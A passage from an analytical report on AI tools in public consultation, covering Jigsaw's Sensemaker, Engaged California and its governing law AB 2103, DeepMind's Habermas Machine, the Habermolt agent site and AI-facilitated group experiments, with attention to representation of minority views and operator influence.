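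The claim that Jigsaw's tool boosted public input nearly 80-fold seems to come from comparing the 7,890 participants with the 100 or so leaders already involved. The two groups' input isn't equivalent, because the leaders had worked through eight themes together, while many participants did little more than vote on other people's statements.

### Do AI summaries leave out minority views?

The organisers wrote in the Washington Examiner (*Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work*) that AI "helped make sure every voice was heard". The best available test of such a claim comes from DeliberationBank, the data set behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, but it contains no data from Bowling Green.

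The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, on subjects from tipping to refugees. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people then gave their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary of the opinions on it for how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. This is a better test than asking officials whether they liked a report, because the raters knew their own views.

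Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers wanted a model that could predict them. They first tried ordinary language models, as is common in AI research, but the correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. They then trained a smaller model on the human ratings. Its overall correlation was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best ordinary model. A correlation of 0.48 is still only moderate, so the results that follow are rough.

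The researchers used their trained judge to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1, with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 0.594 and 0.605. The gap for minority opinions on tariffs, described earlier, was as large as 0.08. The two measures differ, since the averages combine all four ratings and the gap concerns representation alone. Still, a county could not count on closing that gap by switching to the highest-scoring model.

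A gap of 0.08 is also larger than it sounds. The researchers converted the ratings from a five-point scale, on which the gap equals about 0.6 of a point.

Some gap is reasonable, because a summary that reflects the balance of opinion will give less space to less common views. The researchers also relied on people to say whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, which people can get wrong, and counted anyone who was unsure as part of the majority. An average score doesn't show whether an opinion got one short sentence or none, and that difference matters more to the person who holds it.

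The prompt may be part of the cause. It called for an overall summary and did not mention minority views, so clearer instructions might improve the result. The researchers also identify sensitivity to the order of the opinions as a systematic bias, so an operator might change a summary just by sorting the comments differently.

These results suggest that Sensemaker probably described unusual opinions in Bowling Green somewhat less well than common ones. They can't show by how much, because each model in the study received all the opinions at once, with no votes, while Sensemaker works through one subtopic at a time. Sensemaker's method may even be better for describing unusual opinions, because the scores in the study stopped improving once a model had more than about 100 opinions, and most of the Bowling Green subtopics had fewer than that. The gap between common and unusual opinions was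 also much smaller on the study's open question about AI in daily life, which resembles the county's question more than a yes-or-no dispute over tariffs does.

The bigger risk in Bowling Green was probably that a summary would leave out popular ideas on subjects few people wrote about. Bringing in more medical specialists was among the most popular proposals, but the subtopic on specialised healthcare had only 17 ideas, far too few for Sensemaker's top five. The public report includes specialised healthcare because it has a highlight for every topic, but a shorter report might well have left it out.

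The finding about ordinary language models applies only partly to Jigsaw's checks. Spotting an invented statement is easier than predicting whether someone will feel represented, and a model could be good at spotting inventions but poor at predicting how people will feel. To find out whether residents recognised their opinions in the summaries, Jigsaw would have had to show them the summaries and ask.

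### From one county to the whole country

In spring 2025, Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, told Tech Brew that the company was looking for its next close partnership and another concept to test. In August, it announced a partnership with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation founded by Scott Rasmussen. For their project, We the People, they asked roughly 2,400 people across the country about freedom and equality in America, aiming to produce AI-written statements of shared ideals. *"What Could BG Be" Goes Nationwide*, from Kentucky's public television network, KET, presents the project as a successor to the one in Bowling Green.

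In its description of the project, Jigsaw doesn't name a county or other public body that commissioned it. The company and the pollster seem to have chosen each other and the subject, and Jigsaw doesn't explain which of them wrote the questions or had the final say over the published statements. The project was meant to show where Americans stand, not to make policy, so its direct consequences were smaller. But a politician could still quote its list of ideals that Americans supposedly share, and nobody outside the two organisations had a formal role in deciding what went on that list.

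The AI can also do much more than it did in Bowling Green, where residents wrote the ideas and other residents voted on them. With the 2026 toolkit, a model asks people follow-up questions, picks out quotations from their answers and writes propositions that might win broad support. It then ranks these with what Jigsaw calls a simulated jury, in which a model predicts from people's answers whether they would agree with each proposition. The operator can have a model rewrite the top-ranked propositions more simply.

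This comes close to the use of predicted votes that Small and colleagues warned about. Bland results are also likely, as in their test of Claude, because almost everyone supports freedom until someone has to say whose freedom should give way. Jigsaw suggests the important safeguard of putting the highest-ranked propositions to real people in a later poll. That poll could catch propositions that the model wrongly predicted people would like, but not those it wrongly rejected, because they would never be put to a vote.

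## Engaged California: rules for a state-run programme

We the People apparently had no public commissioner. In Engaged California, the state government chooses the subject, runs the platform, analyses the comments and decides what to do about them. The main risk is therefore that the government captures the deliberation it commissions. A governor could pick questions likely to produce welcome answers, and the officials who summarise those answers work for the governor. In September 2026 California adopted Assembly Bill 2103, which sets rules for the programme.

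### Two pilots

The Office of Data and Innovation, a state agency whose director the governor appoints and can dismiss at will, runs Engaged California. It developed the programme with Carnegie California, part of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and used Taiwan as a model. The programme's leaders write in the office's *Engaging Californians* that the programme started with a call from Governor Gavin Newsom and is about realising his vision.

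Newsom launched the first pilot in February 2025, a month after the Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles. Survivors commented on the recovery and ranked their priorities, which led to 19 recommendations. The number of participants is unclear. In May 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) said the pilot had "sought input from thousands of local voices". In October, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item drawn from another press release, said thousands of voices had helped to identify what was needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts over a thousand detailed responses.

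The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Legislative Report* (2025) says the survivors' plan prompted improvements to infrastructure and financial support, then lists buried power lines, $3 billion in federal aid and loans, and waived or deferred building fees. Survivors probably wanted all of this, but the report doesn't identify a decision that officials made differently because of the comments. Any city would have sought federal aid after fires on that scale.

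The second pilot was about government efficiency, the subject of an executive order by Newsom. In August 2025 the California Office of Data and Innovation announced that it would consult 247,000 state employees. Of these, 1,469 (about 0.6%) left 2,477 comments over ten weeks. The governor's office wrote that the ratio of contributions to participants showed people invest in a process when they feel heard. An average of 1.7 comments per participant can't show whether they felt heard, and it leaves out the 99% of employees who did not take part.

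The question was broad enough for employees to raise topics that might be unwelcome to their managers. ACSS, an association of state supervisors, reports in its *Engaged California Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* that recruitment, hiring and retention drew the most ideas of ten topics, and that management culture ranked seventh. Other ideas were very practical. Industry Insider's *ODI Shares Results of Latest Engaged California Conversation* quotes an employee who wanted digital signatures on electronic forms so that staff would not have to "flatten" the files first.

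### The statewide round on AI

On 30 March 2026, Newsom announced that the next subject would be AI and its impact on the workforce. This round opened to every resident on 7 May. A questionnaire asked how AI had affected people's jobs, how they expected it to affect the economy and what the government should do. According to Route Fifty's *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026), it also collected details such as age, gender and ethnicity. The office could therefore see which groups were missing, which was impossible in Bowling Green. After the questionnaire closed on 2 July, the office held small group discussions on Zoom. It had planned to select participants who reflected the state's workforce.

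Engaged California's sign-up page, *Impact of AI on work* (2026), introduced the subject with "a host of concerns" before anyone answered the questionnaire. It listed five: whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap, whether people could trust its work, and what it meant for ethics and privacy. The page listed no benefits, so it may have appealed most to people who were already worried. The list was gone by the time the questionnaire had closed, so anyone who looked up the page then would have seen a more neutral introduction than participants did.

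The state also wrote the glossary for the discussions, which was more balanced. For example, Engaged California's *Participation* mentions that workplace surveillance can both improve operations and threaten privacy.

Engaged California's *What we heard*, published on 13 October, reports that more than 2,700 people took part and acknowledges help from an organisation called Public Democracy LA. The themes with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

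None of these is mainly about jobs, although the questionnaire was. Participants may have widened the subject, which would be a good sign. But officials drew up the themes, and the announcement presented the results as an addition to Newsom's existing AI policies. A sceptic would therefore want to compare the themes with the original comments.

The report also came too late for that year's legislation. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026), Newsom had until the end of September to act on the legislature's bills. On 30 September, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced new worker protections, two weeks before the public could read what participants wanted. Officials could see the comments from May, so the comments may have had some influence,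 but outsiders can't tell whether they did. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will have to handle most of the follow-up.

### What the AI did and what people checked

Staff at the office have been able to use a language model to see which themes are emerging while comments come in, and a model helps sort the comments for the final report once a round closes. The office built its own tools, but neither the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* nor Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, which covers the statewide round, names a model, a supplier or a contract.

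The office originally planned to rank the state employees' most popular solutions, and wrote a prompt to extract problems and solutions from each comment. This didn't work, because many comments contained several ideas and few of the ideas matched closely enough to count. The office then dropped the ranking and sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes. This was more honest than publishing a dubious ranking, but it left officials free to pick the ideas they liked, which was Courant's complaint about the Grand Débat.

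Researchers wrote the first list of categories by hand from a random sample of comments, and the model applied the categories to the rest. Data engineers compared the model's labels with the researchers' and looked for themes that the model used too often. When the model could not place a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to it. The office wrote clearer definitions and labelled the last difficult comments by hand.

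Unlike the British government with Consult, the office doesn't report how large the sample was or how often the model agreed with the researchers. The size matters because a sample can miss an unusual concern. If ten of the 2,477 comments raise the same concern and researchers read a random tenth of the total, there is about a one-in-three chance that they see none of the ten. The model may then have no category for that concern. The office did publish the labelled comments, so readers can look for such gaps.

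In the statewide round, officials also used a dashboard to find policy ideas in comments that people had not written as proposals. This is useful, but it requires more interpretation than sorting comments does. A complaint about a data centre's water use could become a proposal for disclosure, a tax or a ban, and the person who words the proposal decides which.

### How Assembly Bill 2103 became law

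The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2103* (2026) cites the privacy committee's observation that legislators had no part in choosing Engaged California's topics or appropriating money for it, because the administration had set up the programme itself. Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who introduced the bill, was more worried that a future administration would cut or abolish the programme.

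Under the first version of the bill, the office would have selected topics itself and could have spent outside money without the legislature's yearly approval (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). Legislators removed both provisions. The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) records no opposition, and the Assembly approved the final version by 79 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026, and it gives the programme a legal basis from 1 January 2027. The final text is available on the legislation-tracking website GovBuddy (*AB 2103*, 2026).

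| Step | Who decided in the statewide round | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the topic | Newsom announced it | A legislative leader or the Secretary of Government Operations selects it |
| Designing the questions | The office, with outside advisers | The office identifies state agencies to help |
| Recruiting participants | The office | The office seeks a diverse group and reports how it contacted people |
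| Informing participants | The state wrote the web page and glossary | No rule on balance |
| Sorting and summarising | Office staff, using a language model | The office reports the platform and data it used |
| Responding | The state | The office reports what happened to the recommendations, but nobody has to give reasons for rejecting one |

### Can a governor still choose convenient questions?

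Three people can select a topic. Two of them, the Assembly's Speaker and the Senate's President pro Tempore, lead the houses of the legislature. The third, the Secretary of Government Operations, is a member of the governor's cabinet. A topic must define a clear problem, matter to Californians, lead to something the government could do, and benefit from wider input than the usual consultations attract. The law doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that a topic meets these criteria. Residents can't put a topic forward, whereas 5,000 people together can do so on Taiwan's Join platform.

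Suppose a governor wants support for new data centres and is being criticised over housing. The Secretary could select a question that easily meets the criteria, such as how communities should share the benefits of data centres. The Speaker could respond by selecting housing, but the office has to run that deliberation only if one of three further conditions applies.

One is that the legislature appropriates money for the purpose, but the governor can veto individual spending items. Another is that a "state entity" pays from its discretionary funds, and the law defines state entities as executive bodies under the governor's direct authority. The last is a state of emergency, which the governor normally proclaims. The emergency clause makes sense after a fire, when survivors can't wait for a budget, but it doesn't require the topic to concern the emergency.

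A governor can therefore start a deliberation without the legislature much more easily than the legislature can start one without the governor. The April version of the bill required an appropriation in every case, and legislators added the other two options in August. Legislative leaders are also a weaker check when they belong to the governor's party, which is common in California, where *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025) describes a "long-term absence of partisan competition".

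The law would still make a pattern of convenient questions easier to notice, because the office must report each topic and who requested it. But it does not stop a governor from running a similar consultation outside the programme, as Newsom did before the law existed.

### Outside money

The law is stricter with organisations outside state government that help to fund the programme. They may not take part in selecting a topic or in the deliberation. For example, an AI company that paid for a round on AI could not help choose the question or join the discussion.

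The ban does not mention writing the questionnaire, preparing the briefing, supplying the software or sorting the comments. These tasks may not count as taking part in "the deliberation", which the law defines as a structured dialogue among participants. The ban also covers only money for the programme, so a company that donated to the office as a whole, or lent it staff, could apparently avoid it.

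An organisation can have several roles. Project Liberty, for example, advises the programme through its institute and wrote to legislators in support of the bill, citing its experience in building the kind of digital infrastructure such programmes use. The letter is ordinary advocacy, and the ban would not apply unless Project Liberty also gave money. Even then, it could probably keep advising on design.

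State bodies are exempt from the ban, so an agency could pay for a deliberation about its own work and help design it. The law would not prevent a question like the one in Taiwan's 2024 assembly about the commissioners' own evaluation centre.

### Would anyone notice a new model or prompt?

Each February, the office must send the chair of the legislature's joint budget committee a report on its work in the previous fiscal year. For each deliberation, the report must now cover the platform and why the office chose it, the data and its source, and all the recommendations. In later reports, the office must explain whether the government carried out the recommendations and whether they helped. That should make it harder to take credit for everything that happened after a consultation, though the office will be assessing its own programme.

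One reporting clause appears to contain a drafting error. It requires the office to report whether participants met certain criteria, but the paragraph it cites is about keeping the platform up to date. The duty to seek diverse participants is in a different paragraph. Legislators probably rearranged the text and didn't update the reference. The office may well report on diversity anyway, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

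The reports would not reliably show a change of model or prompt. The law defines the platform as the technology, data infrastructure and tools behind a deliberation, so a conscientious office might name the model. It would not have to give the version or the prompt, or say whether either had changed partway through. If someone rewrote the prompt so that comments about layoffs went under "retraining" instead of "job losses", the entries for platform and data could stay the same. Legislators might also wait 19 months for the report on a deliberation held in July.

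The office's own practice is a better safeguard. The office keeps its prompts and a record of model versions in a version-control system, which logs every change. It also describes open data, code and methods as a key principle. With the code, the comments and access to the same model, an outsider could run a replay test. But the law does not require these practices, and a future director could end them.

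Some of this vagueness is deliberate. *You Can Enroll Now in Engaged California*, a notice on democracy.community by someone who works with the programme, explains that the bill leaves the technology open so that the organisers can keep improving the process. That is a good reason not to write a particular product into law, but it doesn't justify leaving out a duty to publish whatever prompts and models the office uses.

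The clause on personal data is also limited. State agencies must remove personal information from the data they supply, and nobody may use personal information collected "in relation to this paragraph" without consent. That paragraph is about agencies' outreach and data, so it may not cover everything participants write about themselves, though general privacy law still applies. This matters to state employees who criticise their managers, because the government running the consultation is also their employer.

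### Who has praised the programme

Most of the favourable accounts of the programme come from people involved in it. The office and the governor describe their own work, and Weinberg is affiliated with Carnegie California, which helps to lead the programme. Weinberg's review also quotes praise from Audrey Tang, who advises the programme.

Weinberg's criticisms are therefore more informative than the praise. The office told legislators that fire survivors could "deliberate in real time", but Weinberg describes a brief written exchange in which people did not have to be online at the same time. Weinberg considers that format generally too limited for difficult trade-offs, and also recommends more representative recruitment, payments to participants and independent evaluation. The new law requires the office to seek diverse participants but does not require payments or an outside evaluation.

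## The Habermas Machine: an AI that writes the group's statement

Engaged California's staff use a language model to sort comments, but the comments stay in people's own words. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, writes a statement on a group's behalf and asks the members whether they agree with it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued, in their summary, that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

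The experiments took place in 2023 and used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Oleart and Palomo Hernández note in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) that DeepMind has used the machine only in experiments and that its designers say they don't intend to use it publicly. But DeepMind published the data, and other researchers have since tested similar methods, looked for fairer voting rules and built a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users.

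### How the machine writes a statement

In most of the experiments, groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour. They had five minutes per question to write their opinions privately. A language model then drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.

The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options two at a time. If a majority would prefer one draft to each of the others, that draft wins, and the rule can still settle the result when no draft does this. The rule also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The system ran this simulated election several times to produce a shortlist, which the participants ranked themselves. The same rule then picked a winner from their rankings.

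Next, participants wrote private criticisms of the winning statement. The system used these to draft revised statements, which participants also ranked. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised winner. The designers stopped after one round of criticism, but an organiser could repeat the cycle as many times as they want.

DeepMind trained both models on earlier participants' reactions. The drafting model learned from statements that people rated highly, and the predicting model learned from how people ranked them. Participants never see the predicted votes, but Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system.

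Participants also never saw one another's opinions, so they learned about the rest of the group only from the machine's statements. If a statement left out someone's argument, only that person knew it was missing and could ask for it to be restored.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

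This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Those two qualities matter more if someone is going to act on the result.

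Neither the machine nor the human mediators received criticisms in that comparison. In other groups, the machine received criticisms and revised its statement, and participants preferred the revision to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might prefer whichever version they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine sometimes ignored the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that took the criticisms into account.

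Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points and one split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. These participants did not hold a conversation, although the paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views". The experiment therefore shows that the machine brought people closer together than reading did, but it doesn't show that the machine would do better than a discussion. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement won,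 which suggests that much of the effect may come from a good joint statement, whoever writes it.

The treatment of minority views is one of the machine's better results. The researchers used each statement's wording to estimate how much it drew on majority and minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. But participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and minorities in 20% to 26%.

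These figures are averages, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out, so they don't guarantee anything to a minority in any particular group. A council that wants to protect every sizeable minority would need a voting rule designed to do that.

Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the machine on a more representative sample, DeepMind and the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on traits such as age, ethnicity and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions. Agreement within groups rose again. The researchers call the exercise a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert evidence and far less time than Ireland's assemblies.

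Across the groups, opinions also shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support also appeared to rise for encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, but the evidence for these shifts was weaker. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

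A bias in the AI could produce this pattern. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards one side also moved further towards that side, and found no statistically significant link. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a slant shared by all the statements. Every group also used the machine, so we can't tell how far opinions would have moved without it.

### How the drafts and the voting rule affect the result

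Suppose five residents use a similar system to decide what to do with the disused bus depot. Under draft A, the depot would become housing. Under draft B, it would become housing with a small park, and under draft C, only a park. Three residents rank A first, then B, then C. The other two rank B first, then C, then A.

Under pairwise majority voting, A wins because three of the five residents prefer it to both B and C. Another common rule gives each resident's first choice two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. B then wins by 7 points to 6, because everyone ranks it first or second. Both results are defensible, since majority voting gives three people their first choice, while the points count favours a compromise that all five might accept.

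The result also depends on which drafts the model writes. With only two drafts, the points count gives a first choice one point and a second choice none.

| Drafts the model writes | Winner by pairwise majority | Winner by points |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | B, by 7 to 6 |
| A and B | A | A, by 3 to 2 |
| A and C | A | A, by 3 to 2 |

A voting rule can only choose among the statements the model has written. If the model never drafts B, A wins under both rules, and the residents may not realise that a compromise was possible. Leaving out C also changes the winner under the points count, although nobody ranks C first. The Schulze method would pick A in all three cases, so adding a weak draft such as C would not change its result.

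A wrong prediction could have a similar effect. If the second model wrongly predicts that one of the three supporters of A prefers B, B wins the simulated election three votes to two. The residents vote on the shortlist afterwards and can reject B, but they can't vote for A if it isn't on the shortlist. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence on the shortlist, even though everyone has equal weight under the rule.

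The designers did little to make the drafts cover a wide range of opinions. They write that they only prevented exact duplicates. Asking for more drafts may not help much. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the machine built on Gemma, an open Google model. That version scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty on an automated measure of how well statements fit people's opinions, where lower is better. It lacked DeepMind's special training, so the original might benefit more from extra drafts, but drafts from a single model may still repeat the same few ideas in different words.

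An organiser who wanted to favour housing could therefore tell the drafting model to avoid "impractical" proposals without changing the voting rule. The residents would rank the drafts honestly, the count would be correct, and the park might never come up. Publishing all the drafts and predicted rankings after the vote would be a simple check. Participants could also add their own drafts.

### Is agreement the right target?

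Critics' main objections are that the machine aims for agreement, that its participants never argue with one another, and that its developer's idea of democracy is built into the design. The designers' 2026 paper addresses parts of all three. The designers first presented it at a Knight First Amendment Institute workshop in April 2025, before some of the criticism appeared, so it isn't a point-by-point answer.

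The dispute over agreement is partly about Habermas. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread him. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, but they can legitimately finish without agreeing, and others can always challenge the result. Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". The machine, by contrast, fails if it doesn't produce a statement people endorse. It also leaves little room for the conclusion that two sides want incompatible things.

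Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI could help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's concern as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and people's freedom to work out their views through communication. For example, five people may accept the same paragraph without having settled anything with each other.

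The designers reply that "common ground" does not have to mean consensus. It can be a set of points that people accept for the sake of discussion, and a statement can record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees. They also describe the machine's statements as non-binding proposals that people can criticise, change or reject. This is a good answer to the charge that the machine closes a debate, since the software does not prevent a council from treating a statement as the start of a discussion.

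It is a weaker answer to the concern about what the machine rewards. DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, so it will describe a disagreement clearly only if it predicts people will like the description. Its designers warn that, in larger groups, optimising for endorsement could lead to short, bland statements, like those Claude wrote when Small and colleagues tested it on Polis data.

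### Can people deliberate without talking to each other?

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra compares the procedure to people sitting in separate pods and talking only to a machine. Sætra argues that this isn't deliberation, because people come to understand one another's values through disagreements and emotional responses. The experiments measured whether people agreed with the statements, but not whether they trusted or respected one another more afterwards.

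The designers accept that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and say that we don't yet know how much this affects the quality of a proposal or people's continued support for it. They also point out that people may be more honest when nobody else knows what they wrote. In their surveys, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one.

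Their best suggestion is that a human facilitator could have the machine draft statements, then edit them and bring them to a group that is already talking. Members could hear one another's reasons directly and notice if the draft left one out. That would meet most of Sætra's objection, but DeepMind did not test this procedure. In its experiments, a person's reasons reached the others only if the model included them in a statement, which is a thin form of deliberation at best.

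Politicians and union negotiators sometimes agree on a text through a mediator who meets each side separately. But they usually know their opponents' arguments already, and they have colleagues who can tell them if the mediator has misrepresented the other side. Five strangers with fifteen minutes for each question have neither advantage.

### Whose idea of democracy does the machine use?

Palomo Hernández argues that the designers' main goals of efficiency, fairness and scale sound neutral but are political choices. The machine treats people's preferences as something to collect and combine, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. It also has no role for parties, unions or other organised groups. Oleart and Palomo Hernández make the same objection to citizens' panels.

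The fairness objection is partly out of date. Palomo Hernández describes a rule from a 2022 version of the system, which picks the statement with the highest average predicted approval. The 2024 version compares rankings instead, and the designers say that an organiser could change the rule to give minorities more weight. But someone still has to choose the rule, and participants in the experiments had no say in it.

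DeepMind also controlled the experiments' agenda. The designers wrote 175 example questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed those that seemed unclear, unsafe or unlikely to produce a varied discussion, which left about 5,500. Palomo Hernández notes that one of the examples asked whether it was a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations, wording that could suggest they had already gone up a lot. But Palomo Hernández accepts that the machine could work just as well on questions that participants or a public body had chosen. A research team needs a supply of test questions, so DeepMind's control of the agenda is a much stronger objection to copying the experiment in a real consultation than to the experiment itself.

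Oleart and Palomo Hernández are more concerned about ownership. They argue that large technology companies develop such tools partly to improve their public image, and that a small group of companies would gain more power over public life if governments adopted the tools. They offer no evidence that Google's interests affected any of the machine's statements. The concern is still reasonable, because a government would not normally let a company draft the public's answer to a question in which it has a stake, as Google would if the question were how to regulate AI.

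The machine's apparent neutrality could make this harder to notice. Sætra warns that people who see an AI as impartial may examine its statements less critically. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* reports that Bakker and Tessler acknowledged in a talk that AI mediation can unintentionally favour some viewpoints because of its training data or the deliberation process.

The designers propose some useful checks in the 2026 paper. Participants could see how the model predicts they will rank the drafts and correct any errors. For a large group, the machine could work in stages. With 1,000 residents, it would write one statement for each of 100 tables of ten, combine these into ten statements and then combine those into one. Residents could read the statements from every stage and see where an idea disappeared.

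Working in stages can, however, lose a minority view. Suppose one person at each table wants the council to keep the depot as a bus station. If each table's statement leaves out its lone dissenter, the views of 100 people, a tenth of the residents, never reach the second stage. Publishing the table statements would not reveal the omission, because none of them would mention the bus station. Someone would have to read the original opinions to find it.

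The 2026 paper also asks who should be responsible for training and running such a system but doesn't answer, so the objection about the developer's power remains largely unaddressed. Showing people their predicted votes would let them correct the model's mistakes about their views, but not decide what the model learns to reward, who trains it or when the company replaces it.

### Habermolt: AI agents that deliberate for people

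The Habermas Machine still requires people to write opinions, criticise drafts and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that can do most of this without them. One of the site's creators, Michiel Bakker, also helped lead work on the Habermas Machine, but Habermolt is not a DeepMind project. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

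Each user has an AI agent, which interviews them and keeps notes on their views. When the user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the subject. The agent can also act alone. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion from its notes. It also ranks the available group statements and can add one of its own. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winner and recalculates the result whenever something changes.

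| Step | Habermas Machine | Habermolt, when the agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which discussions to join | The researchers | The agent |
| Writing a person's opinion | The person | The agent, from its notes |
| Drafting group statements | One central model | The agents |
| Ranking the statements | A model, then the people | The agents |
| Correcting mistakes | The people, during the process | The person, if they check afterwards |

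Even when many agents write the statements and no central model controls the list, a draft may still be missing, because agents that run on the same model may have the same blind spots. Habermolt's own agents run on one of Google's Gemini models, although users can connect an agent that runs on a different model.

The early results suggest this is a real problem. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the software detects no difference in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the subject. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

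Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents that users had connected themselves were just as similar to one another, at 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default positions on a subject were replacing the information the agents had about their users. If so, a deliberation with 54 agents could look like broad participation but mostly record the default positions of one or two language models.

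Changing a few words in a prompt could also make a large difference to the final statement. The researchers compared Habermolt's usual method with nine alternatives in ten deliberations. When they asked a single model to write a statement from all the opinions and told it to be specific, two AI judges gave the result 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on it. Without that instruction, the scores were 1.8 and 1.4.

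It is much less clear whether the specific statements represented people well. Judging on behalf of each agent, an OpenAI model chose the specific statement over the ordinary one in 26% of the comparisons that gave a clear result, while an Anthropic model chose it in 87%. The researchers did not ask any users which statement they preferred. An operator could pick the judge that favors its preferred statement and truthfully report that an independent AI had tested the statement.

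The main safeguard is that users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Habermolt emails them each week about the action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the website's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but many had probably not looked. The model that picks the action could also miss the same mistakes as the agent.

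Habermolt therefore gives its developers influence over decisions that the Habermas Machine left to participants. They choose the default model, how it interviews people, what it remembers and which mistakes it points out to users. Small and colleagues warned against using predicted votes to replace whole groups of people, and an agent that votes from old notes comes close to doing that. Habermolt's users can at least see and change their agent's opinion, whereas people usually can't see or change a model's prediction of their vote.

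Correcting the agent's notes changes only what it does in future. If it has joined fifty deliberations with a mistaken record of its user's views, the user has to find and correct fifty opinions one by one.

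## Experiments with AI facilitators: do they change what groups decide?

The Habermas Machine gives people a written statement that they can reject. An AI facilitator acts earlier, during the conversation, by asking questions, summarizing and deciding when to step in, so it may influence what people think before they vote. The most direct measurements of this influence come from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells the Gemini models.

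### The charity experiments

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Across two experiments, 846 people filled 879 places, some of them taking part more than once. In each of three rounds, group members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately split it again. Groups that ended in closer agreement had more weight in the final donation, which gave members a reason to compromise.

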